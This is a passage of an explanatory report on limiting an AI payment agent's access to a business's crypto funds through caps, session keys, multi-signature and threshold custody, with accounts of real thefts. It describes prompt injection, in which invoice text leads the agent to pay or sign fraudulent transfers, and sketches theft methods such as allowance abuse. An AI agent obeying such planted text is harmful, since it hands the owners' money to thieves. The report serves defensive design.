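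Expiry protects against forgotten keys. The tyre-shop owner in Brazil created his API key in 2021 and received the $7,500 charge in 2026. A key that expired after a year would have been useless by then. Expiry also caps the loss from a theft that nobody notices. If a payout key works for seven days and can spend $2,000 a day, it can spend at most $14,000. This cap holds only if the agent cannot renew its own key.

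Limits on different keys add up. Three keys, each capped at $2,000 a day, allow $6,000 a day in total unless the wallet also limits their combined spending. The same can happen when a business gives its agent a separate $2,000 permission on each of three blockchains.

### Where the limit sits

The business could set the $2,000 cap in the agent's instructions, the software on its server, the settings of a wallet that another company manages, or the code of a smart-contract wallet. Where it sets the cap determines what a thief has to do to get past it.

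| Where the business sets the cap | What it can stop | How someone could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Some honest mistakes | Persuade or confuse the model |
| The operator's server | A manipulated agent | Break into the server, or copy the private key and use it elsewhere |
| The wallet provider | A manipulated agent, or a thief with the server's login | Take over an administrator's login, or exploit a mistake by the provider |
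| A smart-contract wallet | A manipulated agent, or a thief with the limited key | Steal the key that changes the rules, or exploit a mistake in the program or its settings |

An instruction such as "never spend more than $2,000 a day" is easy to add, but the model reads it alongside the invoices and may follow an instruction in an invoice instead. It may also lose track of the day's spending if a new session starts without a record of the last one.

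Software on the server can reliably track how much has been spent, but the blockchain network doesn't check that total. If the server holds the private key of an ordinary account, a thief can copy the key to another computer and send the whole balance from there.

A wallet provider can keep the private key and give the server a login that requests payments. A thief who steals the login can then spend only up to the provider's cap, such as Bankr's $500 a day. The provider must refuse any payment over the cap before it goes through. A warning or a delayed billing cap offers much weaker protection, as in the case of the Google customer who was billed $10,138.

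A smart-contract wallet moves the check onto the blockchain, where all the computers that process its transactions run the same spending rules and reject any payment that breaks them. The business then relies on the wallet's code to apply the cap, rather than on its own server or a provider. A programming mistake in that code could expose the entire balance.

Owners of ordinary Ethereum accounts can now add such rules without moving their money to a new address. Uniswap's *Delegation* explains that, since the Pectra upgrade, an account can adopt a smart contract's code and gain features such as custom permission controls. However, the account's original private key still works and can send transfers that bypass the new rules. If a business leaves that key on the agent's server, the rules limit its other keys but not the most dangerous one.

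### Issuing a session key

A session key is a temporary key with narrow permissions, issued under a stronger key. Suppose the business keeps its payout money in a smart-contract wallet. The owner's key, on the office computer, controls the wallet's rules. The payout server creates a session key and sends the wallet a request to let that key spend up to $2,000 of USDC a day for a week, only on payments to contractors.

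In *ERC-7715* (2024), Isailovic, Rein and colleagues propose a standard format for this request. The server first asks which permissions the wallet supports, then names the blockchain, the account that will pay, the session key's address and the permission it wants. The wallet shows the request to the owner, who approves or rejects it. If the owner approves, the wallet returns a block of data that the server attaches to each later payment as proof of permission.

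MetaMask, a widely used wallet, offers a permission of this type. The sample code in its *Use ERC-20 token permissions* requests 10 USDC a day for a session account, with a one-week expiry. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of an application that buys ETH with 10 USDC from a user's account every day for a month. The user approves the permission once and needn't be online for the purchases.

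Payments go through a smart contract called a delegation manager, which is defined in *ERC-7710*, another proposed standard (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024). The server sends the manager a payment request and proof of its permission. If the permission is valid and covers the payment, the manager calls the wallet, which pays. MetaMask attaches the limits to the permission as "caveats", and the owner signs them with the rest of the permission.

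The example business's session key could be used as follows, with each spending day starting at noon, the time the owner issued the key.

| Time | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 12:00 | The owner issues the key | The key can spend $2,000 before noon on Tuesday |
| Monday, 18:00 | $400 to the designer | The wallet pays; $1,600 remains |
| Monday, 18:05 | $1,900 to an editor on the contractor list | Refused, because the day's total would be $2,300 |
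| Monday, 18:10 | $1,500 to a stranger | Refused, because the recipient is not on the list |
| Tuesday, 12:00 | No request | A new period begins, and the key can spend $2,000 again |
| Tuesday, 18:00 | $1,900 to the editor | The wallet pays |
| The next Monday, 12:00 | Any payment | Refused, because the key has expired |

The editor's $1,900 would have been within the cap on its own, but the contract rejects it because only $1,600 remains. The contract updates the running total in the same transaction as each payment, and the blockchain processes transactions in order, so two requests sent at the same moment can't both use the same $1,600. When the contract rejects a payment, the USDC stays where it is, although the network may still charge a small processing fee.

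On Tuesday the wallet pays the editor without checking whether the invoice is genuine. If the invoice is false, the cap only delays the fraud by a day.

### What the standards actually promise

*ERC-7715* and *ERC-7710* are both drafts, and neither contains the business's daily cap. *ERC-7715* fully defines only the expiry rule and leaves other rules to later standards. Its sample data includes a token permission for which the wallet supports no rules, not even expiry, so the server has to check what a particular wallet offers.

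Software that requests a permission also has to read the wallet's reply. Isailovic and colleagues let a wallet reduce or increase the requested permission if the request allows changes. In their example, an application asks for 500,000,000 of a coin's smallest units, with an expiry time. The sample reply grants 65,536 times as much, with no expiry. Both sums are tiny and the example only shows the format, but software that recorded the request as its limit would be badly wrong. TokenPocket, another wallet company, tells developers to treat the permission the wallet returns as authoritative.

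The standard covers communication between an application and a wallet but leaves enforcement to the wallet, so users must trust that the wallet's developers built it correctly. McPeck and colleagues likewise let each delegation manager use its own format for a permission's terms, and warn that a manager could misinterpret them. Their security section ends with the words "Needs discussion".

A third proposal, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), sets out three public registries, which record agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and independent checks of their work. It describes payments as "not covered here". Its text contains neither spending limits nor a way to revoke an agent's permissions, although Mao and colleagues write in their survey that it introduces both.

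A later version on Ethereum's standards site also excludes payments. Its revocation function lets a client withdraw feedback about an agent. An agent can advertise a wallet address in its registration file, but the standard doesn't restrict what that wallet can spend. A business that relied on the survey and registered its agent might wrongly believe it had capped the agent's spending, when registration had only given the agent a public profile.

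Products built on these drafts also vary. TokenPocket supports caps that reset each period, but its list of common blockchains showed only BNB Chain as online and marked Ethereum, Base and two others as "coming soon". Dynamic, which sells wallet tools to developers, also offers a delegation with no restrictions. It advises developers to use this only in trusted settings, "such as agent wallets you control". That is poor advice for the example business, because the business controls its agent's wallet but not the invoices the agent reads.

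### How much can a thief take under a daily cap?

The worst-case loss depends on the cap, on when the cap resets, and on how long the key keeps working after the theft begins. Call the cap *C*, the length of each period *P*, and the time until somebody stops the key *T*. With fixed periods, such as calendar days, the loss is at most

*C* × (⌈*T*/*P*⌉ + 1)

or the whole balance, if that is smaller. The brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number.

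The formula adds 1 because a theft can begin just before the cap resets. Suppose the cap is $2,000 per calendar day and the owner needs 30 hours to notice a theft and revoke the key. Railway took about 26 hours to remove its attacker, so 30 hours isn't especially slow. A thief who starts at 11 pm on Monday can take $2,000 before midnight, $2,000 on Tuesday, and $2,000 early on Wednesday, before the key stops working at 5 am. The formula also gives $6,000, since 30 hours divided by 24 is 1.25, which rounds up to 2, and adding 1 makes three periods.

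The payout address holds only $5,000, so the thief gets $5,000 if refilling the address requires another key. If the server can refill it automatically from the reserve, the thief gets the full $6,000.

A rolling cap limits spending to $2,000 in any 24 hours, so a thief gains no advantage by starting just before midnight. A thief who takes $2,000 at 11 pm on Monday must wait until 11 pm on Tuesday to take more. In 30 hours, they can take at most $4,000, which leaves at least $1,000 of the payout balance.

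| Time until the key stops working | Most the fixed daily cap allows | Most the rolling cap allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 30 hours | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 60 hours | $8,000 | $6,000 |

The difference between a fixed cap and a rolling cap matters most when the owner reacts quickly. With a fixed cap, a thief can take $4,000 in two minutes, on either side of the midnight reset. Some products don't offer a rolling cap, which needs a longer record of recent payments. The periodic permissions in MetaMask's *ERC-7715 permissions reference* reset at the start of each period, so the fixed-period formula applies to them.

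MetaMask also offers a streaming permission, under which the amount available grows every second. One example in MetaMask's *Use native token permissions* starts at 0.1 ETH and adds 0.0001 ETH a second up to a maximum of 1 ETH, which takes two and a half hours. For the example business, a stream of $2,000 a day would release $2,500 in 30 hours. But unspent money accumulates, so after four days without spending, a thief could immediately take another $8,000 unless the permission had a lower maximum.

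Per-second rates can also look harmless. MetaMask's USDC example allows 0.1 USDC a second, which would come to $8,640 a day, but it caps the total at 2 USDC. If a developer leaves out the maximum, the default is no limit.

This business already limits its loss by holding only $5,000 in the payout address, so a cap adds little. At the earlier 5% yearly chance of a leak from the payout server, the rolling cap reduces the expected loss from $250 to $200 a year. A cap helps far more if the whole $200,000 sits in one smart-contract wallet. If the payout key can spend all of it, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The fixed cap, with 30 hours to respond, reduces that to $300.

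Unlike a cap, a small balance limits the total loss even if nobody is watching. METR took three weeks to notice the theft of its API credits. Over three weeks, a thief with the payout key could take more than $40,000 from the large wallet, $2,000 at a time, but only $5,000 from a separate address that nobody refilled.

A cap can also be too low. If a contractor sends an unusually large bill, paying it may use up the cap and leave the others unpaid that evening. A thief who can't profit from an allowlisted key could still use up the $2,000 by sending it to the wrong contractors. Gong argues for "bounded autonomy", meaning limits that let an agent take as many useful actions as a business can safely delegate. On that view, the right cap is somewhat above a normal day's spending, and the owner approves anything beyond it.

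### Unlimited token allowances

A token allowance can bypass a spending limit that counts only transfers the wallet sends. The approved address collects the tokens through the token's own contract, without going through the owner's wallet, so the withdrawal doesn't count toward the daily limit.

Suppose the session key can call "approve", the function that grants an allowance, as well as "transfer". A thief with the key grants their own address a $5,000 allowance. This call moves no money, so the $2,000 cap doesn't stop it. The thief then uses the allowance to transfer the full $5,000 out of the wallet.

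Many applications ask for an unlimited allowance so that users don't have to approve each purchase and pay another network fee each time. In practice, this allowance is the largest number the amount field can hold, which has 78 digits. If somebody later takes control of the application's contract, they can withdraw every token of that type from every user who still has such an allowance.

An unlimited allowance also exposes money that arrives later. After the thief empties the payout address, the owner might revoke the session key, issue a new one and refill the address with $5,000. The thief can take that money too, because the allowance is a separate permission on the token's ledger and revoking the key doesn't cancel it. To prevent this, the owner has to set the allowance to zero or move to a new address.

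The simplest protection is to stop the session key from granting allowances. If the agent needs an allowance for a purchase, the wallet should limit it to a named spender and the exact price, and count that amount against the daily cap when the key grants the allowance.

### Two failures in November 2026

A smart-contract wallet enforces the permissions its owner wrote, including any mistakes. In November 2026 a wallet made with Safe, a popular system for holding company funds, lost $6.45 million through a role whose permissions were reportedly too broad. The role was defined in Zodiac Roles, an add-on that lets a chosen address take certain actions without the signatures the wallet normally requires.

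Such a role can restrict which contract an address uses, which function it calls and which values it supplies. The "transfer" function on the USDC contract takes a recipient and an amount. If the example business let its payout key call that function without restricting either value, a thief with the key could send the whole balance anywhere.

Ordinary payments wouldn't reveal the mistake, so the owner also has to test for refusals. Before putting money in the wallet, the owner could use the session key to request a payment to a stranger, a payment of $2,001 and a token allowance, all of which should fail.

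An attacker emptied one trader's account of about $10.4 million on Lighter, a cryptocurrency exchange, and another account may have lost about $5.1 million, according to researchers cited in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Assume it's cooked*. Lighter blamed a leaked API key but did not confirm the amounts. The exchange had controls on withdrawals, but the attacker took the money through transactions that the key was permitted to make.

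The key may have leaked without anyone breaking into the machine that held it. EconoTimes' *Lighter Ties One Trader's Account Incident to a Leaked API Key* (2026) reports that, according to Lighter, "nonce reuse" let the attacker work out API keys. A nonce is a secret number that signing software should use for only one signature. If two signatures use the same nonce, anyone who sees both can solve two equations for the two unknowns, the nonce and the key.

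A thief can use a stolen trading key to take money even if the key doesn't allow withdrawals. Suppose the thief has their own account on the same exchange. They offer to sell tokens worth $1 each for $2, then use the victim's key to buy 100,000 of them. The victim loses $100,000, and the thief withdraws the profit from their own account. To stop this, an exchange or wallet would need to limit the price of each trade or the total loss in a day, as well as withdrawals.

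PeckShield, a security firm, traced 640 ETH, worth about $1.12 million, from the Lighter incident to another exchange. It linked the money to a purchase of 2,240 XMR1, a token tied to the privacy-focused cryptocurrency Monero. The 640 ETH is only about a tenth of the $10.4 million.

The example business doesn't trade, but it lets its agent buy data from sellers it has never used. A thief could set up a data service, get the agent to buy worthless price data from it, and collect the $100 daily limit without permission to make payouts.

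### Spending within the limit can still be wasteful

An agent can spend badly even if nobody has hacked it. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how well 12 AI models bought financial data with a client's money. The models paid real USDC through x402, usually a few cents or less per task.

In 80 payment tasks, an agent bought data from simulated sellers, answered a question and filed an expense report. For example, it might have to work out the combined value of two companies from their share prices and filings. Some sellers cheated by charging more than their listed price, asking for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, or delivering the wrong item. A program compared each payment with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's report. There were also 76 research questions, such as why the odds of an interest-rate cut had moved, which used live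 data.

Three models passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks, while the weakest passed 36. The gap was widest in the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers. The table shows six of the 12 models.

| Model | Payment tasks passed (of 80) | Dishonest-seller tasks passed (of 26) | Estimated waste per $100 | Part of that waste from payment errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 | $21.0 | $0 |
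| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 | $32.9 | $0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 25 | $33.9 | $0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 | $58.4 | $15.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 9 | $65.6 | $27.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 | $70.8 | $25.2 |

A budget didn't prevent the common mistakes. When a seller asked for a second payment for the same data, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine.

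In one task, both models had spent $0.012 of a $0.024 budget when a seller demanded another $0.001 for a company filing. Sonnet paid and finished at $0.013. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for $0.010 and finished at $0.022. The benchmark failed Sonnet, even though both models stayed within budget. Paying again was cheaper in this case, but a buyer who always does so is easy to exploit, because a dishonest seller could keep asking for more.

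A spending cap also doesn't measure whether the data was useful. To answer one of the research questions, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna bought the same price history for $0.0075. GLM's answer scored 87 out of 100 and Luna's scored zero.

The waste figures include the cost of running the models. A failed payment task counts as entirely wasted, and a research answer that scores 80 out of 100 counts as 20% wasted. Of the $21 that Fable 5.2 wasted, $19.60 came from points it missed on research questions. Almost all of that $19.60 was computing cost, so the total does not mean that sellers cheated the client out of a fifth of its money. A duplicate charge of $0.001 makes the cost of the whole task count as a payment error.

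Each model attempted each task only once, so the small differences among the leaders mean little, but the gap between 79 and 36 is much too large to be due to chance. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, also operates the service the models ran through. The simulated sellers may be easier or harder to deal with than real ones.

An ordinary program can catch many of the errors. Duplicate payments and charges above the listed price were the main cause of 110 of the 175 failed payment tasks. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before each payment. In the example business, the program that signs payments could keep a list of what the agent has bought and refuse to pay for the same item twice.

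Such a check may be better value than the most expensive model. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $1.43 per payment task, including computing, compared with $0.07 for Luna. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 78 tasks at $0.26 each. A business whose agent pays $0.02 for price data could easily spend more on deciding whether to pay than on the data.

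## What does multi-signature custody add, and how does it fail?

Once the example business has separate keys, $5,850 of its remaining $6,100 expected annual loss comes from the custody key, which controls its $195,000 reserve. Multi-signature custody replaces that key with several and requires signatures from a minimum number of them to move money. An m-of-n wallet requires signatures from any m of its n keys, so a 2-of-3 wallet requires signatures from any two of its three keys.

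### How several keys sign one transfer

On Ethereum and similar blockchains, a smart-contract wallet usually counts the signatures. Suppose the owner, the business partner and the firm's accountant each keep one key on their own device, and the owner wants to move $5,000 from the reserve to the payout address.

1. The owner's software writes a proposal with the recipient, the amount and a serial number that no earlier transfer from this wallet has used.
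2. It computes a short fingerprint of all those fields, and the owner signs the fingerprint.
3. The partner's software receives the proposal and displays it, and the partner signs the same fingerprint.
4. Either of them submits the proposal and both signatures to the blockchain.
5. The wallet's program recomputes the fingerprint and checks the serial number. It also checks that two different keys on its list made the signatures.
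6. The program sends the $5,000 and moves on to the next serial number, so nobody can use the same signatures again.

The signers do not need to be online at the same time. As with dynamic linking, changing the recipient after the owner has signed invalidates the signature. A thief who has only the owner's key can write and sign a proposal but cannot carry it out.

### Threshold signatures

With a threshold signature, several people use their shares of one private key to make a single ordinary signature together, so the blockchain doesn't need to count signatures.

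As a small example, suppose the private key is 7, and the software hides it in the rule "7 plus 3 times the holder's number". Holder 1 receives 10, holder 2 receives 13 and holder 3 receives 16. Any two holders could combine their shares to work out the rule and recover the 7, but one share fits infinitely many rules. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

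The holders can sign without recovering the key. Suppose signing means multiplying the key by a number that stands for the message, such as 5. If the key is 7, the signature is 35. Holder 1, whose share is 10, computes 5 × 10 = 50, and holder 2, whose share is 13, computes 5 × 13 = 65. Twice the first result minus the second is also 35, and neither holder has seen the key. Anyone could divide this signature by 5 to get the key, so a real signature also mixes in a nonce, a secret number used only once, which the holders generate jointly. In a careful system they generate the key jointly too, so that no computer ever has all of it.

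Companies often sell this method as multi-party computation (MPC). The Block's *MPC Wallet* describes Binance Wallet, a consumer product that splits signing authority into three shares and requires two of them for each transaction.

| | Multi-signature wallet | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the public can see | The list of keys, how many must sign, and which ones signed each transfer | One ordinary signature |
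| How to remove a signer | Enough signers approve a new list, and the old key stops counting at once | The remaining holders make new shares, and everyone must delete the old ones |
| What a thief must obtain | m keys, or a mistake in the wallet's program | m shares from the same set, or a mistake in the signing software |
| Where it works | Blockchains that can check several signatures | Almost any blockchain, because the result is an ordinary signature |

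When the list of signers is public, a thief can see how many keys to steal, but an auditor can also see who approved a transfer. With threshold signatures, the auditor has to rely on the key holders' own logs.

If the accountant resigns, the owner and partner can remove the accountant's key from a multi-signature wallet. With a threshold scheme, they can issue new shares, but the underlying private key stays the same. If the accountant keeps an old share and a thief finds another in a forgotten backup, those two shares can still be used together to sign. Moving the money to a new key removes that risk.

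Threshold signing also relies on complicated software. In 2023 the custody company Fireblocks disclosed a group of flaws, which it named BitForge, that let an attacker who controlled one participant extract the whole key. The attacker needed only 16 signatures to do this in some versions but might have needed a billion in others, according to Blockworks' *Crypto wallets patch zero-day vulnerabilities to safeguard user funds*. One flaw, which exposed part of the key when signing failed, arose because wallet companies had departed from the published design. Until wallet companies released patches, a thief could defeat some 2-of-3 wallets from one compromised device.

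### What are the extra keys worth?

If each of n keys leaks independently with probability *p* in a year, the chance that at least m of them leak is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* keys from *n*. Suppose each key in the business's 2-of-3 wallet has the same 3% chance of leaking as the old custody key. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two keys leak is 3 × 0.03² × 0.97. Adding 0.03³ for all three gives 0.26%. The expected loss on $195,000 falls from $5,850 to about $516.

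Leaks become more common because there are more keys. The chance that at least one of the three leaks is 8.7%, but the business loses nothing if it replaces that key before a thief gets a second one. The $516 is somewhat pessimistic because the calculation assumes the business never replaces a leaked key within the year.

The assumption that leaks are independent has a much larger effect in the other direction, making the risk look too low. A single event could expose several keys, known as a common-cause compromise, if all three signers used the same backup service, for example, or the same model of signing device. If such an event has a 1% chance each year, the chance of theft becomes 1% + 99% × 0.26%, or 1.26%, and the expected loss rises to about $2,460.

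Nearly four-fifths of that loss comes from the common cause, which extra keys do not reduce. Moving to a 3-of-5 wallet would lower the expected loss only to about $2,000, and no number of keys could bring it below $1,950. Keeping three keys but halving the common-cause risk, perhaps by using devices and backups from different companies, would lower the expected loss to about $1,490.

#### When the owners lose the keys

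A wallet that is hard to rob can also be hard for its owners to open. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being lost in a year. A single-key wallet then has a 2% chance of locking its owners out that year. A 2-of-3 wallet locks them out only if they lose at least two keys, and the chance of that is 0.12%. A 3-of-3 wallet locks them out if they lose any key, which raises the chance to 5.9%.

| Wallet | Chance of theft | Chance of losing access | Expected yearly loss from both |
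|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 3% | 2% | $9,750 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.09% | 4.0% | $7,900 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.26% | 0.12% | $750 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.003% | 5.9% | $11,500 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.03% | 0.008% | $65 |

These figures leave out events that could make several keys fail at once, which is why the 3-of-5 wallet looks so good. The 3-of-3 wallet is the worst choice in the table, even though it is almost impossible to rob. It would also let any one partner block access to the reserve by refusing to sign. In a 2-of-3 wallet, two dishonest signers can take all the funds without the third signer's consent.

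### Can an agent hold one of the keys?

An agent can be a useful signer. It could notice at midnight that the payout address needs money, write the proposal and add the first signature, so the owner only has to check and sign it in the morning. It could also withhold its signature from a transfer that doesn't match the firm's records.

The agent's signature is weak evidence that a transfer is legitimate, because text in an invoice might lead it to sign a fraudulent one. When choosing *m*, the number of signatures required, the business should assume that a thief already has every key the agent can use. If the agent controls *k* keys, the thief needs only *m* − *k* more.

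| Wallet | Keys a thief still needs after taking over the agent | Expected yearly loss if the agent always signs for thieves |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3, with one key for the agent | 1 of the 2 that people hold | $11,500 |
| 3-of-4, with one key for the agent | 2 of the 3 that people hold | $516 |
| 2-of-3, with two keys for the agent | None | $195,000 |

In the worst case, where the agent always signs for thieves, giving it one key in a 2-of-3 wallet would be almost twice as bad as keeping a single custody key on the owner's computer. If instead the agent's key has a 5% chance of leaking from the payout server and an attacker has a separate 2% chance of talking the agent into signing, the expected loss is about $960 for the 2-of-3 wallet and $40 for the 3-of-4 wallet.

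An agent should never control m keys, the number needed to approve a transaction, because it could then empty the wallet alone. If several agents use the same model or run on the same server, spreading the keys among them doesn't avoid the problem, so the business should count all their keys as one agent's.

### Waiting before a large transfer

A time delay gives signers a chance to stop a theft even after the thief has collected enough signatures. The business could set its wallet to pay up to $5,000 a day immediately but hold anything above that for 48 hours, during which any signer could cancel it.

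Suppose a thief has two keys and requests the full $195,000 at noon on Monday. The wallet's program checks the signatures and records the request on the blockchain, but it won't pay before noon on Wednesday. A monitoring program alerts all three signers, and the one whose key is still safe cancels the transfer. If this worked nine times out of ten, it would cut the $2,460 expected loss to roughly $250, plus whatever the thief took in payments below the limit. If nobody is watching, the transfer goes through on Wednesday.

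Changes to the wallet's rules must also wait, or the thief could use the two keys to remove the delay. Cancelling a request is only a temporary defence, because the thief can submit it again. The business therefore needs a way to move the reserve out of the thief's reach, such as a rescue address with fresh keys, to which any one signer can send the funds immediately. A thief with one key could also trigger that transfer, which would inconvenience the business but gain the thief nothing.

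If one signer can cancel, a thief or a disgruntled accountant with a single key could block every large payment. That is probably tolerable for a reserve the business rarely uses.

### Ronin: five signatures from one break-in

Ronin is a blockchain built for the video game *Axie Infinity*. In March 2022 attackers took 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million USDC, together worth about $600 million, from the bridge that held money players had moved over from Ethereum. Each withdrawal from the bridge needed approval from five of nine computers called validators.

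Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. The fifth signature came from the validator of the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's players and investors. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf while the network was unusually busy. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. When the attackers broke into Sky Mavis, reportedly with the help of a fake job offer, they could produce all five signatures.

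Ronin's multi-signature custody failed because the signers were not independent. The signatures were valid and the wallet counted them correctly, but one company, Sky Mavis, could supply enough of them to move the money. Sky Mavis later raised the requirement to eight of nine signatures, which would have stopped this attack because the intruders would have needed three more from outside the company.

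Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw money. A 48-hour delay would have run out four days earlier.

### Bybit: a false picture of the transaction

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from a multi-signature wallet in February 2025, even though the signers held their own keys and used them as intended. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of Bybit's wallets.

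Bybit's signers used a website run by Safe, the maker of the wallet software. Attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to change the site's code. When the signers opened the proposal, the page displayed the transfer they expected but sent a different transaction to their signing devices.

NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* reproduces the request that proposes a normal transfer from such a wallet. The request includes the recipient, the amount and a field named "operation", which is 0 for an ordinary transfer. The attackers' transaction set this field to 1, which makes the wallet run another contract's code as if it were its own. That code replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled, so they could then empty the wallet without any signatures from Bybit.

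In this case the signing devices received the real transaction but displayed it as a long fingerprint that the signers could not read. A fourth signer who relied on the same website would have seen the same false transfer and probably signed too.

Signers can protect themselves by entering the expected transfer into different software on another computer, computing its fingerprint there, and comparing the result with the one on the signing device. The comparison is tedious, and people with approval fatigue will be tempted to skip it. The wallet could also refuse any transaction with "operation" set to 1 unless it calls a program on an allowlist, which would work even when the signers are tired.

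### Chainflip: one flaw in many machines

Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, divides its signing key among 150 validators and needs 100 of them to sign. In theory, this is very secure. Even if each validator independently had a 30% chance of leaking its share, the chance of 100 or more leaking would be less than one in a billion billion.

On November 21, 2026, an attacker took about $12.6 million from the service's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults. Chainflip's *Incident Report* explains that the transactions had valid signatures, which the attacker had produced outside the network with stolen key shares.

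The attacker began preparing a day earlier by registering a new validator with the minimum deposit of 20,500 FLIP, Chainflip's own token, according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*. This validator never joined the group that signs transactions, but the network let it connect directly to the validators that did. The attacker then used a flaw in a networking library, third-party software for exchanging messages, to run code on those validators' machines and copy their shares.

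The first failure was in the software, and it meant the 150 shares were not independent. They were on different machines with different operators, but the same library exposed them, so an attacker who could break into one machine could use the same method on others.

White notes that Chainflip also replaced its key every three days. Replacing the key makes old shares useless, which should stop a thief who collects one share this month and another the next. This attacker took the money only about a day after registering the validator.

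Early estimates put the loss at $4.9 million. They may not have included the Bitcoin vault, since the attacker took about $4 million in stablecoins and another 520 ETH from the Ethereum vault alone. The attacker quickly exchanged the stablecoins for ETH, which no company can freeze.

The blockchain, or a smart contract on it, would have had to enforce any delay. The attacker never used Chainflip's own software to sign, so a delay built into that software would not have helped.

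### Binance: valid signatures on a thief's orders

The largest of these thefts happened on October 29, 2026, at Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, Binance estimated the damage at about $6.3 billion and said it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. Security Buzz's *The Biggest Crypto Heist Ever Didn't Need a Single Stolen Key* (2026) puts the loss at $6.36 billion, most of which left within about 20 minutes.

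The first statement suggested that the attacker got in through one engineer's laptop. Binance published a fuller report on November 3. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes that report, which describes five months of preparation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloads a tampered developer tool. Binance detects it, replaces the computer and resets his credentials, but the attackers have already learned who his colleagues are. |
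| September | A fake recruiter contacts another engineer. After several interviews, the engineer downloads a coding test that contains malware. |
| October 20 | The attackers use that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. |
| October 29 | They use stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes they take 233 million XRP from five wallets, then move on to other currencies. |
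| November 3 | Binance and its partners have frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. |

The robbed wallets were hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw money without waiting for a person to approve it. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that one of the wallets had sent 18.9 million transactions. No group of people could have approved them all. Donnelly also writes that another exchange, Bitget, lost $387 million the same way in September.

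On Ethereum, the attacker used ordinary transfers for some addresses and delegation for at least one (Tomlin, 2026, *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*). Delegation lets an account adopt a smart contract's code. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) explains that the account can then carry out several actions in one batch, and that the delegation stays in force afterwards. The attacker appears to have deployed a "sweeper", a contract that collects an account's funds, and delegated a Binance wallet to it. The signing service would have had to sign that delegation only once.

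The system lacked an independent check between the request for a withdrawal and the signature. The signing service used its keys for anyone who presented the right credentials, which is known as a confused deputy problem. Nobody had to misread a screen, and nothing in Binance's account suggests that the cryptography was broken. Splitting each key into 100 shares would have made little difference if all 100 machines had accepted the same request.

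The outcome might have been very different if some of those machines had checked something else. Before adding its share, a second system could have looked for a matching customer request in records that the wallet developers could not edit. It could also have refused to sign any delegation to an unknown contract. A payout cap on each hot wallet, enforced outside the signing service, would have limited the damage even if both systems had failed.

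Only Binance and its investigators can see how the attackers reached the signing service, so outsiders can't verify that part of the company's account. The FBI attributes the attack to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies it.

### What could another signer have prevented?

| Theft | What failed | Would more signatures have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Ronin | Independence: one company could produce five of nine signatures | Yes, if other organisations held the extra keys |
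| Bybit | Display: the signers saw a false transaction | Only if an extra signer had used different software to read it |
| Chainflip | Software: one flaw exposed the shares on many machines | Only if enough validators had run different networking software |
| Binance | Independence: one set of stolen credentials could get any withdrawal signed | Only if the extra signer had checked the withdrawal against separate records |

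More signatures protect well against the theft or loss of one key and against one dishonest person. They add little protection when every signer depends on the same website, library or list of orders. For the example business, a third signer who opens proposals in different wallet software adds more protection than a fourth and fifth who use the same software as everyone else.

Adding signers can weaken each signer's check, because someone who knows that four colleagues will look at the same transfer has less reason to look closely. A business that adds a signer should therefore give that person something specific to verify.

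## How could a small automated business divide the three powers, and at what cost?

The example business could keep $195,000 of its $200,000 out of its agent's reach for about $5,000 a year in staff time and delays. A stolen payout key, a misled agent or a breached server could then cost it at most $5,500 before somebody refilled the payout wallet, compared with up to $200,000 if it used one key.

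### The design

The business uses two smart-contract wallets. The reserve wallet holds $195,000 and requires signatures from two of three people: the owner, the business partner and the accountant. The payout wallet holds up to $5,000 to pay for contractors and price lookups. If the business spends about $5,000 a week, two signers refill the payout wallet every Monday. Customers pay into the reserve wallet, because income sent to the payout wallet would increase the amount a thief could take.

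| Credential | Who or what holds it | Where it is stored | What it may do | Cap | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reserve keys | The owner, partner and accountant, one each | Signing devices from different makers | Any two can move the reserve and change either wallet's rules | $5,000 a day; larger transfers wait 48 hours | The other two signers |
| Payout key | The signing program | A server the agent can't log in to | Pay contractors on the allowlist | $2,000 in any 24 hours; expires after 7 days | Any two signers |
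| Lookup key | The signing program | The same server | Pay any data seller | $100 in any 24 hours; expires after 7 days | Any two signers |
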